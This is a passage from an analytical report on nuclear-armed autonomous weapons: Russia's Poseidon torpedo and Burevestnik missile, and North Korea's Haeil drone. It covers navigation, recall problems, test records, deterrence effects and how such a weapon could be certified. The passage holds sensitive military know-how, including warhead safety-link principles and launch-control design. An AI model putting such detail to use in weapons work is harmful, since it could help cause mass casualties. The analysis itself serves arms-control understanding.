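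The submarines are the best-documented part of the programme. Belgorod, which Russia converted from an unfinished cruise-missile submarine, has been in service since 2022. It has four launch tubes for Poseidon according to The Insider, while TWZ's *Russia's new nuclear torpedo carrying submarine has been launched* reports that it has room for six torpedoes. Khabarovsk is the first submarine that Russia designed to carry Poseidon as standard. Construction began in 2014 and the navy expected it in 2020, but the shipyard did not launch it until 1 November 2025. Nilsen reports that work on a second submarine of the class, Orenburg, began in 2025.

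### What the torpedo would have to do alone

Satellite signals cannot reach a torpedo deep under water, so Poseidon presumably relies on inertial navigation, which Snark also used. Small errors in inertial navigation add up over a long journey. If the system drifted by one nautical mile a day, an invented figure, the torpedo would be more than two miles off course after 57 hours. That error might make little difference to an attack on a city with a two-megaton warhead, but it could cause the torpedo to run aground on the way in. The torpedo could correct its position by measuring the seabed's depth with sonar and comparing it with a stored map. This would work only if the map was accurate, and the sonar pulses might help a defender find the torpedo.

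Poseidon would also have to avoid obstacles. At 70 knots it would cover 36 metres every second, so if its sonar detected an underwater mountain a kilometre ahead, it would have less than half a minute to turn. It could not stay 1,000 metres down for the whole journey. The undersea ridge between Greenland and Scotland is less than 900 metres down at its deepest gap, and off New York the torpedo would have to cross a shallow shelf about 100 miles wide. Planners can chart a route around ridges and wrecks before launch, but they can't predict where ships will be.

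It is less clear whether Poseidon would try to evade its pursuers. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian report that it might use AI to avoid anti-submarine forces. They also cite H. I. Sutton, a submarine analyst, who expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route because that would be more reliable. A direct route is easier for a defender to predict. Evasion would make the torpedo harder to catch but also harder to test, because engineers would need to try it against opponents doing their best to stop it.

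None of these tasks requires the torpedo to choose its own target. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it could, and Hruby and Miller judge that it is probably semi-autonomous. A port does not move, so officers can enter its position before launch. Letting software choose between ports would add a risk of error and little military benefit.

Putin said in 2018 that Poseidon could also attack aircraft carrier groups. A carrier travelling at 30 knots could be more than 1,200 nautical miles from its last known position after 41 hours. The torpedo would then need either new information from its owner, which it could hardly receive under water, or the ability to find and recognise the ships itself. In that role it might well count as an autonomous weapon. The analysts' conclusion is well founded for attacks on ports, but much less certain for attacks on ships far from the launching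 submarine.

### The test record

Russian engineers began testing prototypes in the mid-2000s, using a rescue ship and the experimental submarine Sarov, according to 凤凰网. In February 2019 Putin announced that Russia had successfully completed underwater tests, the defence publisher Janes reported (Natalucci, 2019, *Russia completes testing of 'Poseidon' thermonuclear torpedo*). Russia has since postponed the torpedo's operational date several times, according to Portal Obronny.

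On 29 October 2025, Putin said that a submarine had released a Poseidon with a booster engine and that, for the first time, the torpedo's reactor had then started and run for "a certain period of time". TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) dates the test to 28 October. If this was the first time, the tests completed in 2019 did not include a reactor start after release from a submarine.

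He did not say how long the reactor ran, or how far, fast or deep the torpedo travelled. Janes describes the event as a separation trial, meaning a check that the torpedo leaves the submarine properly. Janes, Nilsen and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) all rely on the Russian announcement. Nobody outside the Russian government has publicly confirmed that the reactor started.

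The evidence for Khabarovsk's first voyage is better. Russian military blogs reported that the submarine left Severodvinsk for the White Sea on 17 August 2026, and photographs of it appeared on social media. Nilsen noted the next day that neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had published any official information. A day later the state broadcaster Vesti carried the story in *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море* (Белкин, 2026), but attributed it to Military Watch Magazine. The voyage shows that the submarine can go to sea but is not evidence that the torpedo works.

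Later reports agree that the weapon is unfinished. On 26 July 2026 Putin said that Poseidon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, the state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). Three months later, the headline of Горбунов's *Под шум боя* (2026) in Izvestia announced that the navy had gained a new underwater weapon. But the Chinese digest says that trials were still under way, probably from Belgorod. It adds that the navy may receive Khabarovsk within one or two years and that experts expect the first torpedoes on combat duty before 2030. Russian officials have a motive to exaggerate their successes, so their admission that the work is incomplete is more credible than their claim that a test succeeded.

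Even if the reactor did start, a short run is weak evidence that the torpedo could cross an ocean. For example, if a torpedo broke down on average once in every 100 hours of running, at a constant rate, it would pass a one-hour test 99% of the time but complete a 57-hour crossing only about 57% of the time.

### Whether Russia could test the complete weapon

The Insider argues that Russia can test Poseidon only in separate parts, because a full test would risk an environmental catastrophe if the weapon is as powerful as Russia says. This argument is convincing for a test with a live warhead. In 1946 the United States exploded a bomb of about 23 kilotons under water at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it contaminated many of the target ships so badly that the Navy could not clean them. A two-megaton warhead would be almost 90 times as powerful. A live test would also break the 1963 treaty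 that bans nuclear explosions under water.

However, the same limit now applies to every nuclear missile. The torpedo's reactor sets it apart. Even with a dummy warhead, a Poseidon would have a working reactor on board, and if the torpedo broke down, it could sink with the reactor and its radioactive fuel.

This is a serious risk but probably not a catastrophe on the scale The Insider describes. The Soviet submarine Komsomolets sank in the Norwegian Sea in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes and a reactor much larger than Poseidon's. It has leaked some radioactivity, but monitoring has found little contamination away from the wreck. And if Putin's October 2025 account is true, Russia has already accepted the risk of running Poseidon's reactor at sea.

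Russia could therefore test most of what makes the weapon autonomous. A Poseidon with a dummy warhead could run for 57 hours around the Barents Sea, where Russian ships could follow it and recover it. The tests could include obstacles in its path and submarines hunting it. Engineers could also measure how much radiation from the reactor reaches the warhead compartment and the guidance electronics, a problem that ordinary missiles do not have. But a run in the Barents Sea would not test the maps of the American coast, and a trial run to that coast could cause a crisis.

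Cost may limit testing more than the environment does. Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν για να τρομοκρατήσει* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by The Telegraph, says that Russia planned to have 30 torpedoes and four submarines besides Belgorod. That is one load per submarine if each of the five carries six. It quotes Richard Connolly of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who calls them "boutique" torpedoes that Russia doesn't build in large numbers. Because Russia would have so few, and each has its own reactor, losing many in trials would be too expensive.

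### How long a crossing would take

Horowitz and colleagues calculate how long Poseidon would take to reach New York at 70 knots (70 nautical miles an hour). From the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, it would travel about 2,900 nautical miles in about 41 hours. From Bear Island, at the edge of the Barents Sea, it would travel 4,000 nautical miles in about 57 hours. The longer route, about 7,400 km, is within the range that Nilsen reports.

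The table adds their third starting point, near Bermuda, and two other speeds. The 100-knot column uses El Cronista's figure, and 10 knots is an illustrative speed for a torpedo running quietly.

| Starting point | Distance (nautical miles) | At 10 knots | At 70 knots | At 100 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 3 days | 11 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 12 days | 41 hours | 29 hours |
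| Bear Island | 4,000 | 17 days | 57 hours | 40 hours |

Even at Poseidon's highest claimed speed, a crossing from northern waters would take more than a day, while a ballistic missile takes about half an hour. Poseidon probably could not be both fast and quiet. The power needed to move through water rises with roughly the cube of speed, so travelling at 70 knots takes about 340 times as much power as travelling at 10 knots and makes far more noise. Putin has claimed that the torpedo is quiet, but Sutton disputes this. Izvestia's experts say that few torpedoes could catch it at full speed and that it would be hard to detect at low speed, which may both be true, but it could not have both advantages at once. A Russian commander would have to choose between a two-day crossing that sonar might well detect and a quieter one that takes two weeks.

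### Why radio barely works under water

A long crossing would give Russian leaders time to change their minds, but they would need a way to tell the torpedo. Horowitz and colleagues note that radio communication is difficult under water. The reason is that salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave drives electric currents through the water, and the currents turn its energy into heat. The strength of the wave falls to about 37% over a distance called the skin depth, then to 37% of what remains over the next skin depth, and so on. In typical seawater the skin depth in metres is about

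δ ≈ 250 / √f,

where f is the frequency in cycles per second.

Navies send orders to submarines at around 20,000 cycles per second, where the skin depth is less than two metres. A submarine must therefore come near the surface or float an antenna up to receive them. The US Navy once operated a transmitter at 76 cycles per second, where the skin depth is about 29 metres. At a depth of 1,000 metres, or about 35 skin depths, that signal would be more than a million billion times weaker. Such low frequencies also carry very little information, and the American system took about 15 minutes to send three letters.

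The torpedo could rise at set times to check for orders, but this would slow it down and make it easier to find. Orders could also be sent by sound, which travels very far in the ocean. A coded signal would take about 80 minutes to travel from Bear Island to New York. The torpedo would have to detect it above its own noise, and the transmitter would have to survive the war.

One of Izvestia's experts says that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. Horowitz and colleagues also mention reports of a seabed launcher. If these accounts are right, the torpedo must have a receiver, and an order to stand down might reach it while it waited, though perhaps not once it was travelling fast and deep. Unlike a torpedo aboard a submarine, a waiting one would have no crew nearby to prevent an unordered launch.

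Designers would also have to decide what the torpedo should do if it received no signal. If it continued, a receiver failure would let a recalled attack go ahead. If it needed confirmation to continue, an enemy could defeat it by jamming the signal or destroying the transmitter. A weapon meant for retaliation after a devastating attack almost has to continue without a signal, since its owner's transmitters may have been destroyed.

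### A torpedo still on its way when the war ends

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a Poseidon that nobody can recall would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to a war, because a nuclear strike would be approaching the United States during the talks. Suppose a submarine launches one near Bear Island at noon on Monday and the two governments agree to a ceasefire at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The torpedo would reach New York at about 9 p.m. on Wednesday, 27 hours into the ceasefire.

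Russian leaders could warn the United States. People would then have a day to leave the city, and the US Navy could search for the torpedo, especially if Russia disclosed its route. But American leaders would have to believe that Russia could not stop it, and they would have to keep the ceasefire after losing a city. If Russia said nothing, the explosion would look like a deliberate breach. Russian leaders who foresaw either result might doubt that a ceasefire would last and hesitate to agree to one.

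Missiles cause less of this difficulty, because governments negotiating a few hours after a launch would be dealing mostly with damage already done. With Poseidon, they would have to negotiate over an unknown amount of damage still to come. If Russia had launched six torpedoes and four had exploded, neither government could be sure whether the other two had broken down or were still on their way. Poor testing would matter most here, because an owner who knew the torpedo's reliability and speed well could at least say when the danger would be over.

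Launching from near Bermuda would cut the travel time to about 11 hours, but the submarine would have to approach a heavily defended coast. Russia could also hold the torpedoes back until it was certain that the war could not be limited. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads. If both countries had already fired most of their missiles by then, a ceasefire would save little. The danger is greatest in a smaller nuclear war that both governments still hope to stop.

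Russia might instead launch early to bargain. In the Newsit report, William Alberque, a former NATO official, suggests that at the start of a crisis Russia could put a Poseidon in the water and threaten American submarine bases if the United States intervened. The United States would gain by staying out only if Russia could then hold the torpedo back. For the threat to work, the torpedo must therefore be able to wait and receive orders, or the American government must at least believe that it can.

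### Whether a slow weapon calms its owner

Poseidon's slowness is also the best reason to think that it could make deterrence more stable. A torpedo that needs two days to arrive cannot destroy missiles in their silos before the other side launches them, and it cannot reach inland targets at all. Russia would therefore gain no first-strike advantage from it, and the United States would have little reason to attack first for fear of being disarmed by it. The torpedo also avoids missile defences. If Russian leaders were sure that some retaliation would always get through, they might feel less pressure to launch their missiles on warning.

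Horowitz and colleagues accept that this might improve stability but think the effect would be marginal. Russian leaders also want to threaten command centres, missile fields and other targets far from the sea, and Poseidon would not ease their worries about American missile defences there. The argument would be stronger for a country whose rival had most of its important targets on the coast. Russia has well over a thousand deployed warheads, while the United States has only a few dozen interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, so Poseidon would reassure Russia mainly about defences that the United States might build later.

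The argument also assumes that the torpedo starts far away. A Poseidon waiting 35 nautical miles off the American coast could arrive in half an hour, about as fast as a missile from Russia. It could then threaten submarines in port, but it could not disarm the United States, because other American submarines would be at sea. Izvestia's expert presents this waiting mode as protection against detection, but it would also remove much of the reassurance that a slow weapon gives a rival.

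Horowitz and colleagues also argue that if Russian leaders believed Poseidon could reliably destroy a carrier group, they might be readier to use a nuclear weapon in a crisis. The United States might hold back for fear of this, or it might promise to respond in kind, which would make nuclear escalation more likely. Against cities, a very powerful warhead would be a poor choice for a limited strike meant to end the fighting, because it would invite an equally large reply.

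Russian leaders would also need reason to be confident that Poseidon would work. The one announced run of its reactor, whose length is unknown, does not show that the torpedo would reach its target in a retaliatory strike. Russia's missiles and bombers make this doubt tolerable, but they also make the torpedo less important.

Poseidon's survival also depends on the submarines that carry it. An enemy who could not catch a Poseidon at 70 knots might still destroy Belgorod or Khabarovsk in harbour, with up to six torpedoes on board. Izvestia's experts say that Russia needs at least one such submarine on patrol at all times and will probably have to build more. Until it does, leaders who expected to lose their only available carrier would have a reason to order an early launch. If they could not recall the torpedoes, they would commit themselves to destroying a city before knowing whether the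 war could still be stopped.

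## Burevestnik and Haeil, known mainly from announced tests

Russia apparently intends to launch its other nuclear-powered weapon, the Burevestnik cruise missile, from land, so it does not depend on a few submarines as Poseidon does. North Korea claims to have a nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Haeil. Outsiders know both weapons mainly from tests that the two governments chose to announce. However, foreign instruments can detect traces left by a missile with a reactor, while a small drone under water near North Korea's coast leaves very few.

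### How the missile could fly for days

In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) estimated the missile's size from Russian videos by comparing it with familiar objects in the factory, including a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck. They put its length at about 9.5 metres and its wingspan at 5.6 metres. From these dimensions they calculated how much thrust it needs, and concluded that its engine is almost certainly a nuclear turbojet.

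An ordinary turbojet compresses incoming air and heats it by burning fuel, and the hot air drives a turbine and leaves as a jet. In the Burevestnik, the air is probably heated by passing through the reactor core instead. A solid-fuel rocket lifts the missile before the reactor takes over, according to VietNamNet's *Tên lửa Burevestnik của Nga ‘bất khả chiến bại’*. Hecla and Kemp estimate that the reactor produces about 4.3 megawatts of heat in level flight. Climbing and the final manoeuvres would take more than 15 megawatts, and because reactors change power slowly, the missile may also burn some chemical fuel during them.

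American engineers once studied a nuclear engine that would have kept the Snark missile flying for up to 200 hours. In Project Pluto they built a much larger nuclear engine and ran it on the ground, but the United States never flew a nuclear-powered missile. Hecla and Kemp say the projects ended because Congress saw no clear military purpose for them. Fakti.bg's *The US has no analogue to the Russian Burevestnik missile* instead attributes their end to technical difficulties and progress in ordinary rockets.

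Passing air through the reactor core saves weight but makes the exhaust radioactive. Hecla and Kemp calculate that Burevestnik would release more than 5 terabecquerels (5 trillion radioactive decays a second) of radioactive gas for each megawatt-hour of flight. At cruising power, a 15-hour flight would release more than 300 terabecquerels. The reactor may also be sensitive to moisture, debris and changes in air density, so a flight in dry Arctic air would not show how it behaves in heavy rain.

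### What the guidance has to do

Russia says the missile covered 14,000 km in about 15 hours, an average of about 930 km/h, or 260 metres a second. VietNamNet reports that it may fly only a few dozen metres above the surface. At that speed, it would have less than eight seconds to climb over a ridge it detected two kilometres ahead.

The Burevestnik would also have to know where it was. A good inertial system on an aircraft drifts by roughly one nautical mile an hour, so after 15 hours the missile could be about 28 km off course. An enemy could jam satellite navigation, and a missile flying low under cloud could not steer by the stars as Snark did. Like Poseidon, the Burevestnik could compare the terrain below with a stored map, but this would not work over the open sea.

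According to Hecla and Kemp, informal statements by people close to the Russian military suggest that Burevestnik may change its route in response to air defences. Like evasion by Poseidon, such rerouting would make the missile harder to test but leave it semi-autonomous if officers had chosen the target.

Radio works much better in the air than under water, so Russia could in principle send new orders to a Burevestnik in flight, probably through a satellite. No public evidence shows that the missile can receive them. It also has no known way to land, so a recalled missile would probably have to crash somewhere with its reactor and warhead.

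Russian commentators describe the Burevestnik as a "revenge" weapon for use after an attack. Hecla and Kemp note that it could also loiter where radar can't detect it and strike at a set time, so they don't rule out a role in a first strike. Like a Poseidon waiting off the American coast, a loitering Burevestnik would take away much of the reassurance that a rival gets from a weapon being slow.

### The test record

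| Date | Event | Reported outcome | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | At least 13 tests | Two partial successes | US intelligence assessments |
| 8 August 2019 | Recovery of a missile near Nyonoksa | Explosion; five to seven deaths | Radioactive traces, a seismic signal and US statements |
| October 2023 | Test flight announced | Success, according to Russia | Movements of US air-sampling aircraft |
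| 21 October 2025 | Flight of 14,000 km in about 15 hours | Success, according to Russia | Norway confirmed the launch area and a longer flight than before |
| August 2026 | Preparations for another test | No launch reported | Aircraft and ships near the test site |

The figures for the early tests come from Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*, a Ukrainian summary of other reports, and from VietNamNet. In 2018 CNBC, citing people familiar with a US intelligence report, said the missile's longest flight until then had lasted about two minutes and covered 22 miles.

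Many Western experts were sceptical of Burevestnik when Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, according to the Associated Press's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). Russia gave no technical details. The Arms Control Association describes the October 2025 flight as the missile's first long-range test.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that two service members also died. According to Censor.NET, these two died later, presumably from acute radiation sickness.

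Russian officials never named the weapon and blamed an "isotope power source," which gets its heat from radioactive decay rather than a chain reaction. But the Russian weather service detected short-lived fission products in nearby Severodvinsk. Some have half-lives of hours, so a chain reaction must have produced them very recently. Hecla and Kemp conclude that the missile carried a reactor and that a chain reaction started while a crew was recovering it. An American official told the United Nations in October 2019 that the missile had lain on the seabed since a failed test the year before.

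Measurements outside Russia were less clear. Norwegian instruments recorded a rise in radioactive iodine but no other fission products. Hecla and Kemp say that Russia switched off monitoring stations along the expected path of the plume. These stations belong to an international network for detecting nuclear explosions, but the host country can cut off their data.

The accident shows that a failed nuclear-powered missile can remain dangerous for more than a year. If one had come down in another country, the recovery crew would have been foreign and might have known much less about it. The accident does not show that the missile was likely to start a war, since it happened on Russian territory, during a recovery, and apparently long after the missile had failed.

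### What one long flight proves

Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) describes the missile taking off from a Russian Arctic island, turning, and flying in loops for hours. If Hecla and Kemp are right about the engine, the missile was the first nuclear-powered aircraft to fly. Norwegian officials confirmed that it flew "significantly longer than before" but gave no distance or duration. American WC-135 aircraft, which collect radioactive particles and gases from the air, had moved to the region. The US government does not seem to have published what they found, so the public evidence for a long flight is stronger than the evidence that the reactor powered all of it.

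Even if the Russian account is true, one flight gives only a rough idea of reliability. A missile that broke down on average once every five hours would complete a 15-hour flight only about 5% of the time, so the flight is good evidence that the Burevestnik is more reliable than that. But a missile that broke down on average once every 15 hours would complete the same flight 37% of the time, so the test can't rule out that breakdown rate. At that rate, the missile would complete an eight-hour flight to Washington only about 59% of the time.

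The flight is even weaker evidence if Russia made several attempts and announced only the best one. For example, a missile that worked one time in five would have a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Observers saw activity at the launch site in August 2025, and Russia may have made short, unannounced test flights then.

The missile also flew close to home, where Russian aircraft could track it and nobody was trying to shoot it down. That is a reasonable test of the engine, but a much weaker test of whether the missile could cross an ocean without satellite navigation, find its way over unfamiliar ground and get past air defences.

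### Status in late 2026

Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, reported on the flight to Putin on 26 October 2025. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, he said testing had been successfully completed. But in May 2026 Putin said that work on the missile was still "in the final stage". Three months later, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which record data from missile tests, were on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, as The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported. Nilsen also reported ships in the area. VietNamNet, citing two Western think tanks, says the missile has not entered service.

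Russia seems to have begun preparing to deploy Burevestnik before tests had shown much about the missile. Satellite images from 2024, a year before the first long-range flight, show a probable launch site under construction beside a nuclear weapons store near Vologda, north of Moscow. According to Castanet, Putin told Gerasimov after that flight that they still needed "to determine the possible uses" of the weapon. This fits Hruby and Miller's observation that development often runs ahead of testing. But building a launch site doesn't mean missiles are on alert, and Russia has apparently continued to test.

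### Haeil

On 24 March 2023 North Korean state media announced a test of an underwater drone called Haeil, which means "tsunami". They said its mission was to enter enemy waters and destroy ships and ports with a radioactive wave, and that it could be launched from any coast or towed behind a ship. They also claimed North Korea had tested it more than 50 times in the previous two years. Each of the three tests announced in 2023 supposedly ended with a non-nuclear test warhead exploding.

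| Announced | Version | Claimed time under water | Claimed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | Haeil | 59 hours 12 minutes | Not given |
| 28 March 2023 | Haeil-1 | 41 hours 27 minutes | 600 km |
| 8 April 2023 | Haeil-2 | 71 hours 6 minutes | 1,000 km |
| 19 January 2024 | Haeil-5-23 | Not given | Not given |

The January 2024 test appears to be the last that North Korea has announced. State media described the weapon then as still under development.

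The claimed figures give a speed of about 14 km/h, or less than eight knots. At that speed the drone would take about a day and a half to travel from Wonsan, on North Korea's east coast, to the South Korean port of Busan, and a little over two days to reach the American naval base at Sasebo in Japan. A large battery-powered craft could plausibly move that slowly for three days.

South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff judged in 2023 that North Korea had probably exaggerated or invented its Haeil test results, and that the drone was at an early stage. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said he could not rule out deception. He also questioned why North Korea would put scarce nuclear material in a slow drone rather than a ballistic missile. A drone is vulnerable in port before launch and to anti-submarine forces afterwards.

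Panda's objection is a good reason to doubt that Haeil is central to North Korea's plans, but a weaker one to doubt that it exists. A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike might want a few weapons of a different kind, even inferior ones. The tsunami claim is less credible, for the same reasons as the similar claim about Poseidon.

The published evidence is not enough to determine how well the drone works. Photographs of a drone and an underwater explosion cannot establish that the drone travelled for 59 hours beforehand. It has no known reactor, so foreign aircraft would have no radioactive exhaust to collect. Satellites could not have followed it along its supposed routes, which were loops near the North Korean coast at depths of 80 to 150 metres. South Korean or American sonar may have recorded something, but neither government has published such data.

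Outsiders know much more about Burevestnik's failures than about any failures of Haeil, even though Russia mostly did not announce them. The same is true of Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile. Digi24's *Amenințări și teste eșuate* reports that four of Sarmat's first five tests failed, and that satellite images from September 2024 showed a crater where a silo had been. North Korea has announced no failure of Haeil, and outsiders could not easily have detected one.

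### The 2022 law on automatic retaliation

In September 2022, six months before the first Haeil announcement, North Korea's parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. It also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

"Automatically" could mean either that a computer would launch the weapons or that officers already have orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a system like Perimeter. Its leaders have reason to want one, or to make others believe they have one, because South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership in a war.

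The North Korean law's condition for retaliation is broader than Perimeter's. The Soviet system needed signs of a nuclear explosion as well as a loss of communications. The North Korean law requires only an attack, which could be conventional, that endangers the command system. An American strike on a radar or communications centre might therefore meet the condition and cause inadvertent escalation, even if the Americans meant the attack to be limited.

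Haeil does not fit the law well, since a drone that needs a day and a half to reach Busan can't be used to retaliate immediately. Missiles are the more obvious choice. The drone could be useful as a reserve if the missiles were destroyed, but officers would then have to launch it during a war, perhaps without contact with the leadership. Like Poseidon, it would be hard to recall.

### How a test can serve as a signal

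The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent. Russia and North Korea have instead publicized their tests of Burevestnik and Haeil. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals, which a government can send whether or not they are true, and indices, which are hard to fake. A press release about a test is a signal, while a 15-hour Burevestnik flight that Norway can detect is closer to an index.

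Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a weapon works. If the owner would announce a successful test whether or not it worked, the announcement should not change that estimate. But if the rival's own instruments detect a long flight, which a working weapon would manage 80% of the time and a faulty one 20%, the estimate should rise to 80%. By this reasoning, the Burevestnik flight deserved much more weight than any Haeil announcement.

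Governments also use tests to signal their intentions, mainly through timing, and can do so even if the weapon does not work. Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025) interprets the October 2025 flight and a nuclear drill the same week as a message that Russia would not give in to Western pressure over Ukraine. In *On the Horizon*, a collection from an American think tank, Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025) likewise describe Russian nuclear signalling as an attempt to deter Western support for Ukraine. North Korea called its January 2024 Haeil test a response to a naval exercise by the United States, South Korea and Japan.

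A government that wants to impress its rivals needs a successful test on a convenient date, so it has a reason to choose an easy route and good weather over a difficult trial that would teach its engineers more.

A successful signal can also encourage the rival to build something similar. Fakti.bg reports that after Russia began preparing its 2026 test, an American columnist called for a US nuclear propulsion programme. The US government has not confirmed any such plan, so this is only slight evidence of arms-race pressure.

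### Planning against a weapon that may not work

A rival has to decide how to respond to Haeil or Burevestnik while unsure whether either weapon works. The choice depends on the expense and losses each option would bring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 20% chance in a crisis that a drone will destroy a port, at a loss of 100. The expected loss is 20. Sonar and barriers that cost 5 and halve the risk would reduce the expected loss by 10, so they are worth buying. A first strike that removed the risk but brought a loss of 60 through retaliation would not be worth it. If the chance were only 2%, the sonar and barriers would reduce the expected loss by just 1, so they would not be worth buying either.

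A 20% chance of losing Busan would also be a strong reason not to start a war with North Korea. Planners considering an attack would therefore be wrong to count on the weapon failing, and those considering a first strike out of fear would be equally wrong to assume it is certain to work.

Early detection may be the most useful defence against the Burevestnik. The flight from Vologda to Washington would take about eight hours, which could leave time to track the missile and question Moscow about it if it were detected early. But because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 20 metres above the ground can detect a missile flying at 50 metres only when it is within about 48 km, or about three minutes' flight. Radar aircraft can see much further, and VietNamNet notes that the missile's low speed and long flight would make it easier to intercept once it was found. Such aircraft would also pose little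 threat to Russia's other nuclear forces, so buying them would give Russian leaders less reason to fear for their ability to retaliate.

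## How a nuclear-armed autonomous weapon would be tested and certified

Foreign governments have to judge Burevestnik and Haeil from outside. The owner of such a weapon can learn much more, because it has the designs and software and can run any trial it can afford. Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed submarine that patrols for 60 days with one nuclear-armed missile. Officers ashore choose the target before the submarine leaves. The submarine has to stay hidden, avoid other vessels and listen for orders by radio. It must launch the missile if a valid order arrives and bring it home otherwise.

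### Deciding what the submarine must never do

Engineers begin with a specification, a written list of what the submarine must and must not do. Each item has to be precise enough to test. "Avoid other ships" is too vague, but engineers can check whether the submarine stays at least 500 metres from any vessel more than 20 metres long.

The hardest item is what the submarine should do if it loses radio contact, a choice that Poseidon's designers also face. Engineers could make it go home, stay on patrol or fire, but political leaders must make that decision, and testing would not correct a bad one. Suppose they decide that the submarine will finish its 60-day patrol and return, and will never fire without an order.

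The specification also determines which American rules would apply. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, this submarine would probably count as semi-autonomous because people chose the target. It would have to pass the same kinds of tests as an autonomous weapon but would not need the directive's special review by senior officials. If the navy changed the specification to let the submarine choose among several enemy ports, that review would be required.

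The next step is hazard analysis. Engineers list the outcomes they want to prevent, such as a nuclear explosion on board, a launch without an order, a collision, or the loss of the submarine where someone else could recover the warhead. They work backwards from each outcome with a fault tree, as Barrett did for Perimeter. They also work forwards, asking what would happen if each pump, sensor and program failed. The safe response to one failure often creates another danger. For example, a leaking submarine could surface to avoid sinking with its warhead, but a rival might then capture it.

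The analysis can cover only what the analysts think of. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies "normal accident theory" to the control of nuclear weapons, which holds that unforeseen interactions make some accidents unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems. The American false alarms of 1980 fit this description.

### Safety limits for the warhead

American warheads have had numerical safety limits since March 1968, when Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, issued them. The chance of a premature nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident, such as a fire, a plane crash or the sinking of a submarine. If each warhead in an arsenal of 5,000 exactly met the lifetime limit, the chance that any of them would explode prematurely in normal conditions would be about one in 200,000.

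Engineers can't burn a million warheads to demonstrate these figures, so they rely on a few simple devices whose behaviour they can predict from physics. The US Department of Energy's (2004) qualification standard for its safety staff lists four principles behind these devices: isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

Isolation means a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the warhead. Electricity can cross the barrier only through switches called strong links, which are tough enough to survive most accidents. Incompatibility means a strong link closes only when it receives a pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit would be very unlikely to produce. American designs typically use 24 pulses of two kinds, which allow about 17 million patterns.

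Inoperability depends on weak links, which are parts that fail early in an accident and without which the warhead cannot explode. One example is a capacitor that a fire would ruin well before damaging the strong links. Independence means no single event should defeat several protections. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* quotes an Energy Department rule requiring several sets of strong links, weak links and barriers "nested within one another".

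These devices suit an uncrewed submarine well because they need nobody on board. If a battery caught fire, the heat would disable the warhead. But the United States took decades to apply them throughout its arsenal. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which summarises an expert panel's findings from around 1990, reports that the navy, air force and army would have to modify or retire most of their weapons to meet the modern criteria. Some weapons lacked the data for a credible safety analysis. The US Department of Defense (1996) acknowledged in a safety manual that tests had not extensively covered combinations of accident conditions. A fire followed by flooding would presumably be one such combination.

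The limits also leave out launches caused by faulty software, a serious danger on an uncrewed submarine. They cover accidental explosions, but if faulty software went through a correct launch sequence, every strong link would close as designed. The navy could reduce this danger by keeping the warhead's unlock code ashore and sending it only with a launch order, so that no program on board could unlock the warhead by mistake. American missile submarines reportedly use a similar arrangement, in which the launch message gives the crew the combination of a safe that holds a key. But the uncrewed submarine could not retaliate if the enemy had destroyed every transmitter.

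### Proving the release code

The program that checks launch orders should be as small as possible and run on its own computer. Suppose this computer has eight operating states, such as "on patrol", "order received" and "missile unlocked". Of the 56 possible changes from one state to another, the specification might permit a dozen, and only one should lead to "missile unlocked". If ten yes-or-no signals can affect the computer, it has 8 × 1,024, or 8,192, combinations of state and signals, and engineers can check them all in less than a second.

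Larger programs have too many combinations of inputs to test them all, but mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification for every input. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. They reported in 2009 that it had about 8,700 lines of code and that the whole effort took about 20 person-years. The F-35's software is more than 2,000 times as long. A navy could prove its submarine's release code correct, but could not realistically do this for all of the submarine's software.

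A proof that the release code meets its specification assumes that the processor works and that the specification is right. If the specification did not distinguish real orders from exercise orders, the code could meet it perfectly and still unlock the missile during an exercise. A similar confusion occurred in 1979, when exercise data reached working screens at NORAD.

### Simulation and trials at sea

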